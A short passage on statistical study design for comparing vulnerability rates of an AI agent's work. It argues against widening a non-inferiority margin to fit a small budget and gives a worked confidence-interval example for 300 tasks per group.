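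Widening the margin until the affordable study is big enough adds no expense but is the worst option. The European Medicines Agency says it is not good practice to define "an arbitrary achievable margin", and that researchers should admit when a feasible trial cannot show what they want. If an organisation can afford only 300 tasks per group and both rates are near 5%, its confidence interval will extend about 3.5 percentage points either side of the estimated difference. It can publish that interval, use it to plan a larger study, and keep the agent on work where a vulnerability would do little damage.
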